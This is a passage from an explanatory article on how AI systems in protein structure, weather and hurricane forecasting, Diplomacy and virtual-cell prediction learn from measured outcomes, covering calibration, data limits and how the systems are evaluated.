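They corrected the scores without changing AlphaFold. For each cutoff, they fitted a curve that converts ipTM into a probability of success. They required that the curve never go down, so that it could not reverse the ranking, and chose the one with the lowest squared error against the recorded outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure). On complexes left out of the fitting, the Brier score for high quality fell from 0.32 to 0.11 and the average gap fell to about 1 point. AlphaFold's output already contained the information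 needed for a well-calibrated answer, but the score that users saw was not a well-calibrated probability.

The curve did not transfer reliably when Sagadinov and colleagues applied it unchanged to 304 complexes from another collection, the AlphaFold Database. It still helped at the strictest cutoff, but at the other two it gave worse probabilities than raw ipTM. About 30 measured examples from the new collection were enough to bring the average gap at those cutoffs below that of the raw score. That is a modest requirement for protein complexes, but someone still has to measure some answers in each new area before the confidence there can be trusted.

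Researchers who make predictions on a large scale already use confidence to decide what to publish. The Scientist reports that a group including DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute predicted almost 31 million complexes in 2026 and released 1.8 million, about 6%, as high-confidence structures. The rest were low-confidence or still under analysis.

### AlphaFold 3 and the regions nobody can measure

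AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and ligands (small molecules that bind to proteins, as most drugs do). Like many image generators, it uses diffusion. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Different starting positions can lead to different structures.

AlphaFold 3's diffusion method also introduced a new kind of error. Many proteins have disordered regions with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew these as long, loose ribbons that were easy to recognise. A diffusion model tends to produce something realistic everywhere, so early versions of AlphaFold 3 filled disordered regions with compact, plausible structure that does not exist. Experiments usually cannot locate atoms that keep moving, so PDB entries tend to leave these regions blank, and training had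 no data there to correct the invented structure.

To reduce the invented structure, DeepMind added predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model, including their ribbons, to the training data so that AlphaFold 3 would learn to copy them. The team said this greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it, and that the invented regions usually carry very low confidence. DeepMind went back to imitation where experimental outcomes gave no training signal, and it worked because the older model's failures happened to look less like real structure.

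Disagreement between samples may be another warning sign. If a model's samples for one problem are spread over many arrangements, the model is probably uncertain. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tests this on seven co-folding models, which predict a protein and its ligand together. Its examples include one complex for which all 25 AlphaFold 3 samples are wrong, so drawing more samples and picking one would not always help.

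### Accuracy on unfamiliar proteins

The answers in a blind test are secret, but they can still resemble something in the training data, and performance falls when they don't. AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate when the alignment had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 added little. Removing either of two large sequence databases lowered the average score at CASP14 by less than 1 GDT point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because of very large losses on a few proteins.

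The decline is steeper for drug-like molecules. Apheris counts only about 10,600 PDB structures that contain an approved or investigational drug. On the public benchmark PoseBusters, AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position, and the developers of several rival models report similar figures. According to Apheris, accuracy drops for drug-like ligands on proteins that public data barely covers, and for antibodies bound to their targets. Apheris sells a way to train on private data, so it benefits from this claim, but independent researchers have found similar weaknesses.

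In 2025, researchers at the University of Basel altered protein–ligand problems in ways that, by the laws of physics, should have changed the answer, but the models' predictions hardly responded to changes in key structures (summarised by the Chinese news portal NetEase in *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料*, 2026). This suggests that the models often recall a similar complex from training and have not learned why the molecule binds. Recall gives the right answer for a protein that resembles a known one, so an average over familiar cases would not distinguish recall from understanding.

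Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, says its newer system, IsoDDE, does better. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist, told Scientific American that he was especially impressed by its predictions for molecules vastly different from its training data, which he called "the really hard problem". The evidence comes from Isomorphic's own report.

### What 20,167 private structures added

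Drug companies have measured many protein–ligand structures that they keep secret. If co-folding models struggle because too few of these structures are public, training on the companies' data should help. Five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) tested this in 2026 with OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3 from AlQuraishi's group. DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's trained parameters confidential, and it still grants access to them only at its discretion and for non-commercial use.

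The companies used federated learning. Each one trained a copy of the model on its own structures, inside its own systems, and sent out only the updated parameters. A central program averaged the parameters and returned the combined model for the next round. The process used 20,167 structures and took less than ten weeks.

For testing, the companies held back 1,056 other structures, choosing projects that were unlikely to appear in one another's training data. The tests measured the share of predictions with a high-quality interface between protein and ligand (a local accuracy score of at least 0.8) and the share that placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position.

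| Model | High-quality interface | Ligand within 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the private training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the strongest public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| OpenFold3 after the private training | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The jointly trained model also beat every version that a single company had trained on its own data. According to NetEase's article, the researchers trained another copy of OpenFold3 only on public structures up to November 2025. It did clearly worse than the joint model, so newer public data does not explain the gain. Predictions of how proteins touch one another also improved, from about 40% for public models to 62.6% on a subset of 443 complexes, although the researchers had not trained the model for this.

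The result fits the idea that a shortage of measurements was limiting the model, but the Russian business magazine Инк notes that the work had not been peer reviewed and that outside researchers cannot freely test the model. The team had not tried it on public benchmarks or compared it with the newest systems. The test cases came from the same five companies as the training data, so some may resemble training structures from the same company. Even after the training, the model misplaced more than half of the ligands.

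The number of public measurements is also growing. OpenBind, a British-led project, aims to publish more than 500,000 protein–ligand structures within five years. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that the project's first release, in August 2026, included an open model and 717 new structures for evaluating predictions.

### CASP after AlphaFold 2

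CASP has moved on to harder problems. At CASP16 in 2024, the assessors found that predicting the fold of a single section of a protein was close to solved. Complexes were still difficult to predict, especially antibodies bound to their targets. Most of the leading groups used a version of AlphaFold as the core of their method.

The next contest, CASP17, concluded with a meeting in Rome in November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several first places, including for single proteins and in the overall ranking for protein complexes. The centre, one of the winners, supplied the information, and the report gives no accuracy figures that would show how much the field has improved since 2024.

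The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the candidate structure it estimates is most accurate, without knowing the measured structure. This helps only if its estimates are good. CASP tests that skill separately by having entrants estimate a predicted structure's accuracy before the measured one is public, and the team reportedly ranked first in all three parts of that test.

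## How did machine-learned weather models overtake physics-based forecasting?

Machine-learned weather models learn from records of past weather, which weather services have kept for decades. Each day adds new outcomes to check forecasts against, whereas biologists have to measure protein structures one at a time. But nobody can replay a week of weather to see what else might have happened, as a Go program can replay a position.

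The traditional method, numerical weather prediction, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and gives each box a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. A supercomputer uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. This takes hours, according to Freedman in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind, and the US National Weather Service runs another, the Global Forecast System (GFS). Scientists can improve these models with better equations or more computing power, but *GraphCast* (2022) points out that the models cannot learn directly from past weather data.

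GraphCast, a DeepMind system, does learn from that record. Its neural network takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state a few hours later, and it is trained by comparing each prediction with the record. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own prediction as the next input, so errors in one step carry into the next. A later DeepMind system that works the same way moves forward six hours at a time, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

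GraphCast predicted hundreds of variables ten days ahead in under a minute. It was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 targets than the best operational systems that issue a single forecast. Each target was a combination of a variable, a height and a number of days ahead.

### ERA5, a record that is partly a simulation

GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by ECMWF. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave many gaps, especially over the oceans. To fill them, ECMWF runs a physics model over past decades and keeps correcting it towards the available observations.

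Suppose the physics model puts a place at 20°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 23°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives

$$\frac{20 \times \tfrac14 + 23 \times 1}{\tfrac14 + 1} = 22.4 .$$

ERA5 does something like this for millions of values at once. Where no instruments are nearby, its values come mostly from the physics model.

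GraphCast therefore learned partly from the output of the kind of model it went on to beat. It could still do better because ERA5's values for a Friday use measurements made that Friday, which no forecast issued on Monday can use. Training against ERA5 corrects many of the errors that a physics model makes between Monday and Friday, but it cannot correct errors in ERA5 itself.

ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. They tested two DeepMind models that had trained on ERA5 and then, more briefly, on the analyses ECMWF uses to start its own forecasts. The models' cyclone winds were still too weak and close to those in ERA5.

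Physics models handle the still air near the ground at night poorly, and AI models may also have inherited the resulting errors in night-time temperature from their training data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found a weaker version of the same day–night pattern of errors in AI models and suggest this explanation.

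In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that testing against ERA5 also favours AI models, because those models learned to reproduce its particular estimate of the weather. The team tested against ECMWF's starting analyses instead, though they say this probably gives physics models a slight advantage. Wessel and colleagues also used ECMWF's starting analyses, and confirmed their results against weather station observations.

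Most AI models also need a physics model to supply the starting state for each forecast. Wessel and colleagues note that models that forecast directly from observations have begun to appear. Such a model would be less affected by the physics model's errors, but it would have to handle the gaps in observations that a reanalysis fills.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Developers scored the early AI models mostly by squared or absolute error. For a forecast $x$ of an uncertain quantity $Y$, such as tomorrow's wind speed, the expected squared error is

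$$E[(x-Y)^2] = (x-E[Y])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

As with the Brier score, the forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when the forecast equals the average of the possible outcomes. Forecasting the average therefore minimizes expected squared error.

Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town. The wind there will be 100 km/h if it hits and 20 km/h if it misses. A forecast of 60 is always off by 40, so its squared error is 1,600. A forecast of 100 is off by 80 half the time and exactly right otherwise, so its average squared error is 3,200. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore favours 60, a wind speed that will not occur. Across a whole map, this averaging makes sharp storms weak and smooth, and the effect grows in longer-range forecasts because more paths are possible.

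Physics models don't have this problem, because each run is one physically possible future. To show the range of possibilities, forecasters run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. DeepMind built AI versions of this. GenCast generates each forecast by diffusion, the method AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms. Its successor, FGN, which DeepMind released as WeatherNext 2, learns from a score for the whole ensemble called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

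$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\right)^2 dz .$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the actual value $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each $z$, the squared difference between the two is a Brier score, and the integral adds these scores up. The CRPS is therefore also a proper scoring rule.

If half of the ensemble forecasts 100 km/h for the town and half forecasts 20, $F(z)$ is 0.5 for every speed between them. The squared difference is 0.25 whatever happens, and over a range of 80 km/h it adds up to 20. A single forecast of 60 scores 40, and an ensemble with every member at 100 also scores 40 on average. The ensemble that shows both possibilities in the right proportions gets the best score on average.

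Wessel and colleagues measured the gain from this approach on temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble, and GenCast's was 17% better. Statistical corrections to the physics ensemble, which many weather services apply before issuing forecasts, improved its CRPS by 14%.

When an ensemble's spread is right, the ratio of its spread to its actual error is 1. For ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble, the ratio was 0.65 to 0.7 at short range and about 0.88 at five days, so the ensemble was overconfident. The AI ensembles were well calibrated overall. During a heatwave on 19 July 2022, London at noon was hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble had forecast three and a half days earlier.

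### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

Hurricane forecasts made in real time can be used to compare models with human experts. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast every six hours. After the season, it compares its forecasts and those of the main models with where each storm went. In 2025, NHC forecasters used AI models in their daily work for the first time.

The table gives average track errors, in nautical miles, from the final report on that season, *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026). A track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of a storm's centre. HCCA is the NHC's blend of models, and the baseline uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's current motion.

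| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| NHC official | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| HCCA blend | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| ECMWF physics model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| GFS | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| Baseline | 293.5 | 428.8 | 230.9 | 403.7 |

The final figures barely change the comparison from a preliminary tally, which put five-day Atlantic errors at 165 for DeepMind and 360 for the GFS. But the GFS was easy to beat. Its five-day forecasts were not far ahead of the baseline, and for Hurricane Melissa they were off by more than 500 miles on average, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. ECMWF's physics model did almost exactly as well as DeepMind's at five days in the Atlantic, though the figures there cover only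 59 forecasts, so a few storms have a large influence on them. DeepMind's advantage is clearer at three days and in the eastern Pacific.

In August 2026, DeepMind published a paper on its cyclone model in *Nature*. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of about a day. The NHC's figures for 2025 are roughly consistent with this. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day error was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the ECMWF physics model's two-day error of 65.2. By day five, the gain had disappeared in the Atlantic but was still more than a day in the eastern Pacific.

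DeepMind's model also beat the NHC's official track forecasts at every range up to four days in the Atlantic, though only slightly at four, and from 36 hours onwards in the eastern Pacific. It did so even though the official forecasters could consult the AI models, including its predictions, while they worked. Forecasts are scored against a "best track" that NHC specialists draw after each storm by reviewing the evidence. This involves some human judgment, and Cangialosi and colleagues describe the track as subjectively smoothed. The best track is still an outcome signal because the specialists are reconstructing what happened rather than forecasting it.

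The results were different for intensity, the storm's strongest sustained wind. At three days in the Atlantic, DeepMind's model and the official forecast both had an average error of 14.6 knots. ECMWF's physics model had an error of 29.6 knots, only slightly better than the baseline's 31.0. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model was less accurate than the official forecast at every lead time.

ECMWF also runs an AI model, AIFS, which in 2025 predicted hurricane tracks better than ECMWF's physics model but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The weak cyclone winds in ERA5 are a likely reason. DeepMind also trained its cyclone model on a database of the measured tracks and strengths of nearly 5,000 storms, and the model predicts a storm's maximum wind directly instead of deriving it from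 a smooth map.

DeepMind's model works on a grid with points about 28 km apart, much coarser than the grids of specialised hurricane models. Forecasters had thought a fine grid was necessary for good intensity forecasts, and DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why its model does so well without one.

In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that adjusts AIFS's cyclone intensities after the forecast. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applied only to the single AIFS forecast, and ECMWF was still testing it on the ensemble, which hurricane forecasters rely on more.

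The 2026 season has been similar so far. Lowry gives preliminary figures up to 6 September that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled without ECMWF's models. DeepMind's model had the most accurate track forecasts of any public model in the figures across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. It matched the official forecast on intensity, but HCCA was more accurate than both.

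Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in early October 2026, followed the same pattern. Physics models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The NHC's blended forecast was better at predicting the hurricane's strength.

### Does learning from the past fail on records?

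A model that learns only from past weather might be expected to fail when the weather does something new. Zhang and co-authors seemed to confirm this in a global comparison in 2026, which found that AI models were worse than physics models at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Other researchers found the opposite. Biegert and colleagues looked for the reason by testing three AI models and ECMWF's high-resolution physics model on the same forecasts for 2022. They counted a record whenever the value at a grid point passed the extreme for that month in the years 1979 to 2017. These are the results for heat, over land:

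| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |

The physics model correctly predicted more records because it predicted many more of them overall, but about two-thirds of those predictions were wrong. The AI models predicted too few records, as expected of models trained to forecast something close to the average.

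A study that scores only the cases where a record occurred counts misses but not false alarms, so the best strategy is to predict an extreme every time. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert and colleagues reproduced Zhang's result with such a score. The AI models did much better at longer ranges with a score that also counts false alarms, but that score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Someone deciding whether to open cooling centres might prefer the physics model's errors.

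The models' predictions contained roughly the same amount of information about record-breaking weather, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. They differed mainly in calibration, which is easier to fix than missing information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected the calibration statistically before comparing models, and found that GraphCast and FuXi, another AI model, were the most informative on extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

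Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which give a range of possible values. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of actual records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. Statistical correction reduced the figure for ECMWF's ensemble to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often and still had worse Brier scores than the AI ensembles.

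This is good evidence that AI models can forecast record heat, but it covers only heat over land in one year. It is weaker evidence that they can forecast unprecedented weather, because a record for one place in one month may resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere or in another season. A state of the atmosphere unlike anything in the training data would be a harder test, and these studies don't isolate such cases.

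The evidence on wind is less favourable to AI models. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN gave better probabilities for a cyclone's location than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed closer to the reference. Physics models still have an advantage in forecasting peak winds, at least over AI models that learned cyclone winds only from gridded records.

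### Why forecasters still blend models

Blending models cancels errors they don't share, as it did for the network that learned chess from many weak players. If one model places a storm 60 miles too far east and another places it 40 miles too far west, their average is only 10 miles too far east. Blending helps most when the models' errors are unrelated, so an accurate model of a new kind is especially useful. According to the abstract of DeepMind's *Nature* paper, quoted in *WeatherNext*, adding the AI model to a weighted blend substantially improves the blend. The NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its blends in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

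Unlike a plain average, HCCA weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its known biases, so it too learns from outcomes. It had the smallest five-day Atlantic track error in the table above, ahead of DeepMind's model and the human forecasters.

Forecasters also find AI models harder to scrutinize. Franklin told CNN that the models are "kind of a black box" and that nothing ties them to physics. Forecasters can trace a physics model's forecast to a weather system they can examine, but the reason for an AI model's forecast may be unclear even when the forecast is right. Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's operations division, says hurricane specialists look at live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure.

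The NHC also wants its forecasts to be stable as well as accurate, because an evacuation is hard to organise around a forecast that keeps changing. A model may move a storm's predicted landfall back and forth every six hours. DeepMind's did so early on with Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in September 2026, though its track errors were much smaller than the official forecast's. The NHC changes its forecast gradually and waits to see whether a shift lasts, and Lowry says it knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so.

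## What did these domains supply that made it possible?

Go, protein structure and weather supplied very different outcome signals. The table compares these signals, using AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold 2 and the weather models that learned from ERA5 as examples.

| | Go | Protein structure | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the score | The rules, which determine the winner | Atom positions that laboratories measured | A record of past weather, in which a physics model fills the gaps |
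| Scored examples | 29 million games in the longest AlphaGo Zero run, with no upper limit | About 170,000 structures | About 58,000 states of the atmosphere, from 40 years at six-hour steps |
| Cost of one more | A minute or two of computing | Often months or years of laboratory work | Little, since weather services take the measurements anyway |
| Wait for the score | Until the game ends | None for a structure on record, otherwise until a laboratory measures it | None for past weather, up to two weeks for a new forecast |
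| Can the system create its own trials? | Yes | No | No |
| How much the scores cover | Every finished game, though self-play neglects some kinds of position | Mostly proteins that hold still, with few drug-like molecules | The whole globe every day, but no weather that has never happened |
| Human knowledge still used | The exact rules and the symmetry of the board | Curated measurements, databases of related sequences, physical and evolutionary constraints in the network | The physics model behind the record, which also supplies most starting states |

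The figure of 170,000 structures comes from *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the 2024 Nobel lecture by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. The number of structures is larger than the number of different proteins because laboratories often measure the same protein more than once.

The protein and weather systems used outcomes that scientists had collected over decades, mostly for other purposes. AlphaFold 2 didn't have to wait for laboratory measurements because the ones it needed already existed when its training began. Slow and expensive measurement becomes a problem where the existing data have gaps, as with drug-like molecules.

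The examples also differ in how much information each one provides. A Go game gives one result for a couple of hundred moves, which is partly why the program needed millions of games. A protein with 300 residues has 44,850 pairs of residues, and a measured structure gives a distance for nearly all of them. A weather record gives hundreds of values at each of many points around the globe, while the answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit.

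### Hassabis's three criteria

In his lecture, Hassabis listed three things that make a problem suitable for AI. It should have a massive combinatorial search space, where choices multiply into far too many possibilities to check. It should also have a clear objective to optimise against, and a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a typical protein could take an estimated 10^300 shapes. In both cases, he said, the system learns a model of the environment and uses it to guide a search towards the objective. He thinks many other problems fit this pattern, including the search for a drug molecule.

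The size of the search space explains why older methods failed, and perhaps why experts left so much room for improvement, but not why learning worked. This explanation doesn't fit weather forecasting very well, because the models learned to predict what usually follows from a given state rather than to find the best of many possible futures.

Data and a simulator are also not interchangeable, although the last criterion treats them that way. A simulator lets a program try an unusual move and find out what happens, whereas a fixed record limits it to learning from cases that somebody measured. AlphaGo's developers ran into this limit when their position-judging network memorised human games, and they fixed the problem by generating new games.

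### Silver and Sutton's account

Silver and Sutton put more weight on trials. They think an agent should act in the world over long periods, observe the consequences and learn from them, so that its data improves as the agent improves. Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

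Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems. They propose a reward that adapts to the user. For someone who asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a score, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

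This seems reasonable for fitness, but for truthfulness it brings back some of the problem it was meant to solve, because a user's satisfaction would decide which measurements count. Someone who wants to hear that a supplement works could end up steering the reward towards measurements that suggest it does. Silver and Sutton say that people's reactions could reveal a bad reward and help correct it, but they acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

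Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, was more cautious a few months earlier. In *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?* (2025), he argues that learning from millions of trials needs rapid experiments and an easy way to check whether one has won. Computer games offer both, and he thinks mathematics might too, but he considers general super-intelligence far off. Silver and Sutton partly agree about speed, noting that a new drug still needs real-world trials and that this may slow AI's improvement.

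Varoquaux's conditions fit AlphaZero better than they fit AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, which ran no experiments of their own. A program therefore does not need rapid trials if people have already recorded enough outcomes of the right kind.

### Diplomacy, where a perfect simulator was not enough

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Everyone writes down orders for their armies and fleets, then reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so players need allies even though only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

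No-press Diplomacy meets all of Hassabis's criteria. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn, the rules give a clear score, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA only on games it played against itself.

DORA first played a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 as France, which is much harder to play. Like KataGo, it was vulnerable to an opponent trained solely to beat it, which won about 90% of their games.

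The result was different in the seven-player game, where equally good players would each average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11.0%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA was therefore very strong when most of the other players were copies of itself, but below average when they had all learned from people. The researchers then trained DORA again from a different random start. Each version did badly against six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

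The researchers attribute this to the game's many workable sets of conventions. Two allies attacking a province must agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, but an agent that learns one through self-play will fail among players who expect the other. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that reaches the equilibrium through self-play cannot lose on average, whoever it plays. Self-play has no such theoretical guarantee when success depends on cooperation, even with unlimited computing.

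The following year, the team published an agent that kept its self-play close to human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a network to imitate people, then had the new agent, Diplodocus, maximise

$$u - \lambda D .$$

Here $u$ is the expected score, $D$ measures how far the agent's choices depart from the imitation network's, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures are penalised. Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%. Always playing B has a $D$ of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for always playing A. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, B is the better choice only if it raises the expected score by more than 0.22. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, an improvement of 0.0003 is enough. When planning a move, Diplodocus modelled players as having a range of $\lambda$ values, some of them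 high enough to keep play close to human habits. After the first turn it used the lowest value for its own moves, so it predicted fairly human behaviour from others but could choose moves that exploited it.

The team tested the agents in 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. These are the results among the 43 entrants with at least five games:

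| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, held less closely | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best response to an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are 3 to 4 percentage points, and the researchers say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than those margins. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

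Human games were plentiful, and Paquette, Lu and colleagues had trained an earlier agent on more than 150,000 of them (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Using human games did not limit Diplodocus to human strategies. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a later Diplomacy agent, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced people usually avoid. It played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. Zijlstra adopted some of its ideas but still finds its full opening uncomfortably committed to a single ally.

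DORA's score was accurate, but the other players in its simulator were not people. A system that had to learn about elections or markets in a simulator would face a similar gap between its simulator and real people. Language is also a convention. The 2022 paper notes that a self-play agent in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English. A system that reports facts to people therefore needs to learn some things by imitation, including what words mean, even if it learns everything else from outcomes.

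### RNA, where measured examples are scarce

RNA molecules also fold into shapes, and researchers score predictions of those shapes against laboratory measurements, as they do for proteins. But structures of RNA alone make up only about 1% of the Protein Data Bank. When CASP added RNA in 2022, the best entries came from groups whose experts guided the modelling, and deep-learning methods did worse. DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaFold 3 beat the best fully automated AI entry from that contest, but not the best entry that had human help.

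The lack of data is a likely reason, but RNA is also a harder problem in other ways. Many RNA molecules are flexible, and an alignment of related sequences gives less information about the shape because RNA has four bases, while proteins have 20 amino acids. More measurements might not bring the kind of progress they brought for proteins.

### Predicting how cells respond to a genetic change

Hassabis's lecture also mentions a "virtual cell", a model that would predict how a cell behaves. Researchers have started with a narrower task. They use CRISPR gene-editing tools to turn one gene up or down in many cells, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A model must predict these changes for a gene, or pair of genes, that nobody has tested. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, too many to test in experiments.

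*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately crude methods. Five of the models were foundation models, large networks first trained on data from many cells. In one test, the models learned from experiments that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the results for another 62 pairs. One crude method just added the effects of the two genes, so if one gene raises a measurement by 1.0 and the other by 0.5, it predicts 1.5. It used no data from pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

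Adding two genes' separate effects gives the wrong prediction when the genes interact, and a good model should find these interactions. The data contained 5,035 identified interactions, about 4% of the possible cases. No model was better at finding them than a method that always predicts no change. For single genes missing from the training data, none of the models tested consistently predicted the response better than the average of the responses seen in training.

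Misuse might explain some of these failures, so the researchers asked the models' developers to check the code. The test used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but *Systema* also found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

A simple linear model, first trained on the same kind of genetic experiment in another type of cell, consistently beat the other approaches. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells had brought only a small benefit. Records of undisturbed cells seem to be of little help in predicting the effects of an intervention, while records of other interventions do help. The same may be true in other fields.

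Researchers have also struggled to agree on a score. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, ran a public contest in 2025 with data on 150 genes for training and 100 more for the final test. The score combined three measures, each weighted against a simple baseline (BiopharmaTrend, 2025). Over 1,200 teams submitted results. According to a bioinformatician's blog post, *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025), some teams found they could raise their scores severalfold by transforming the numbers, for example by increasing their variance. In some cases, transformed random data scored better than the top models.

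Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures, though they had improved on some, such as telling the effects of different genes apart. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder contest. Models must make predictions in six cell lines without having seen data on disturbed cells from those lines, and the organisers are releasing no training set.

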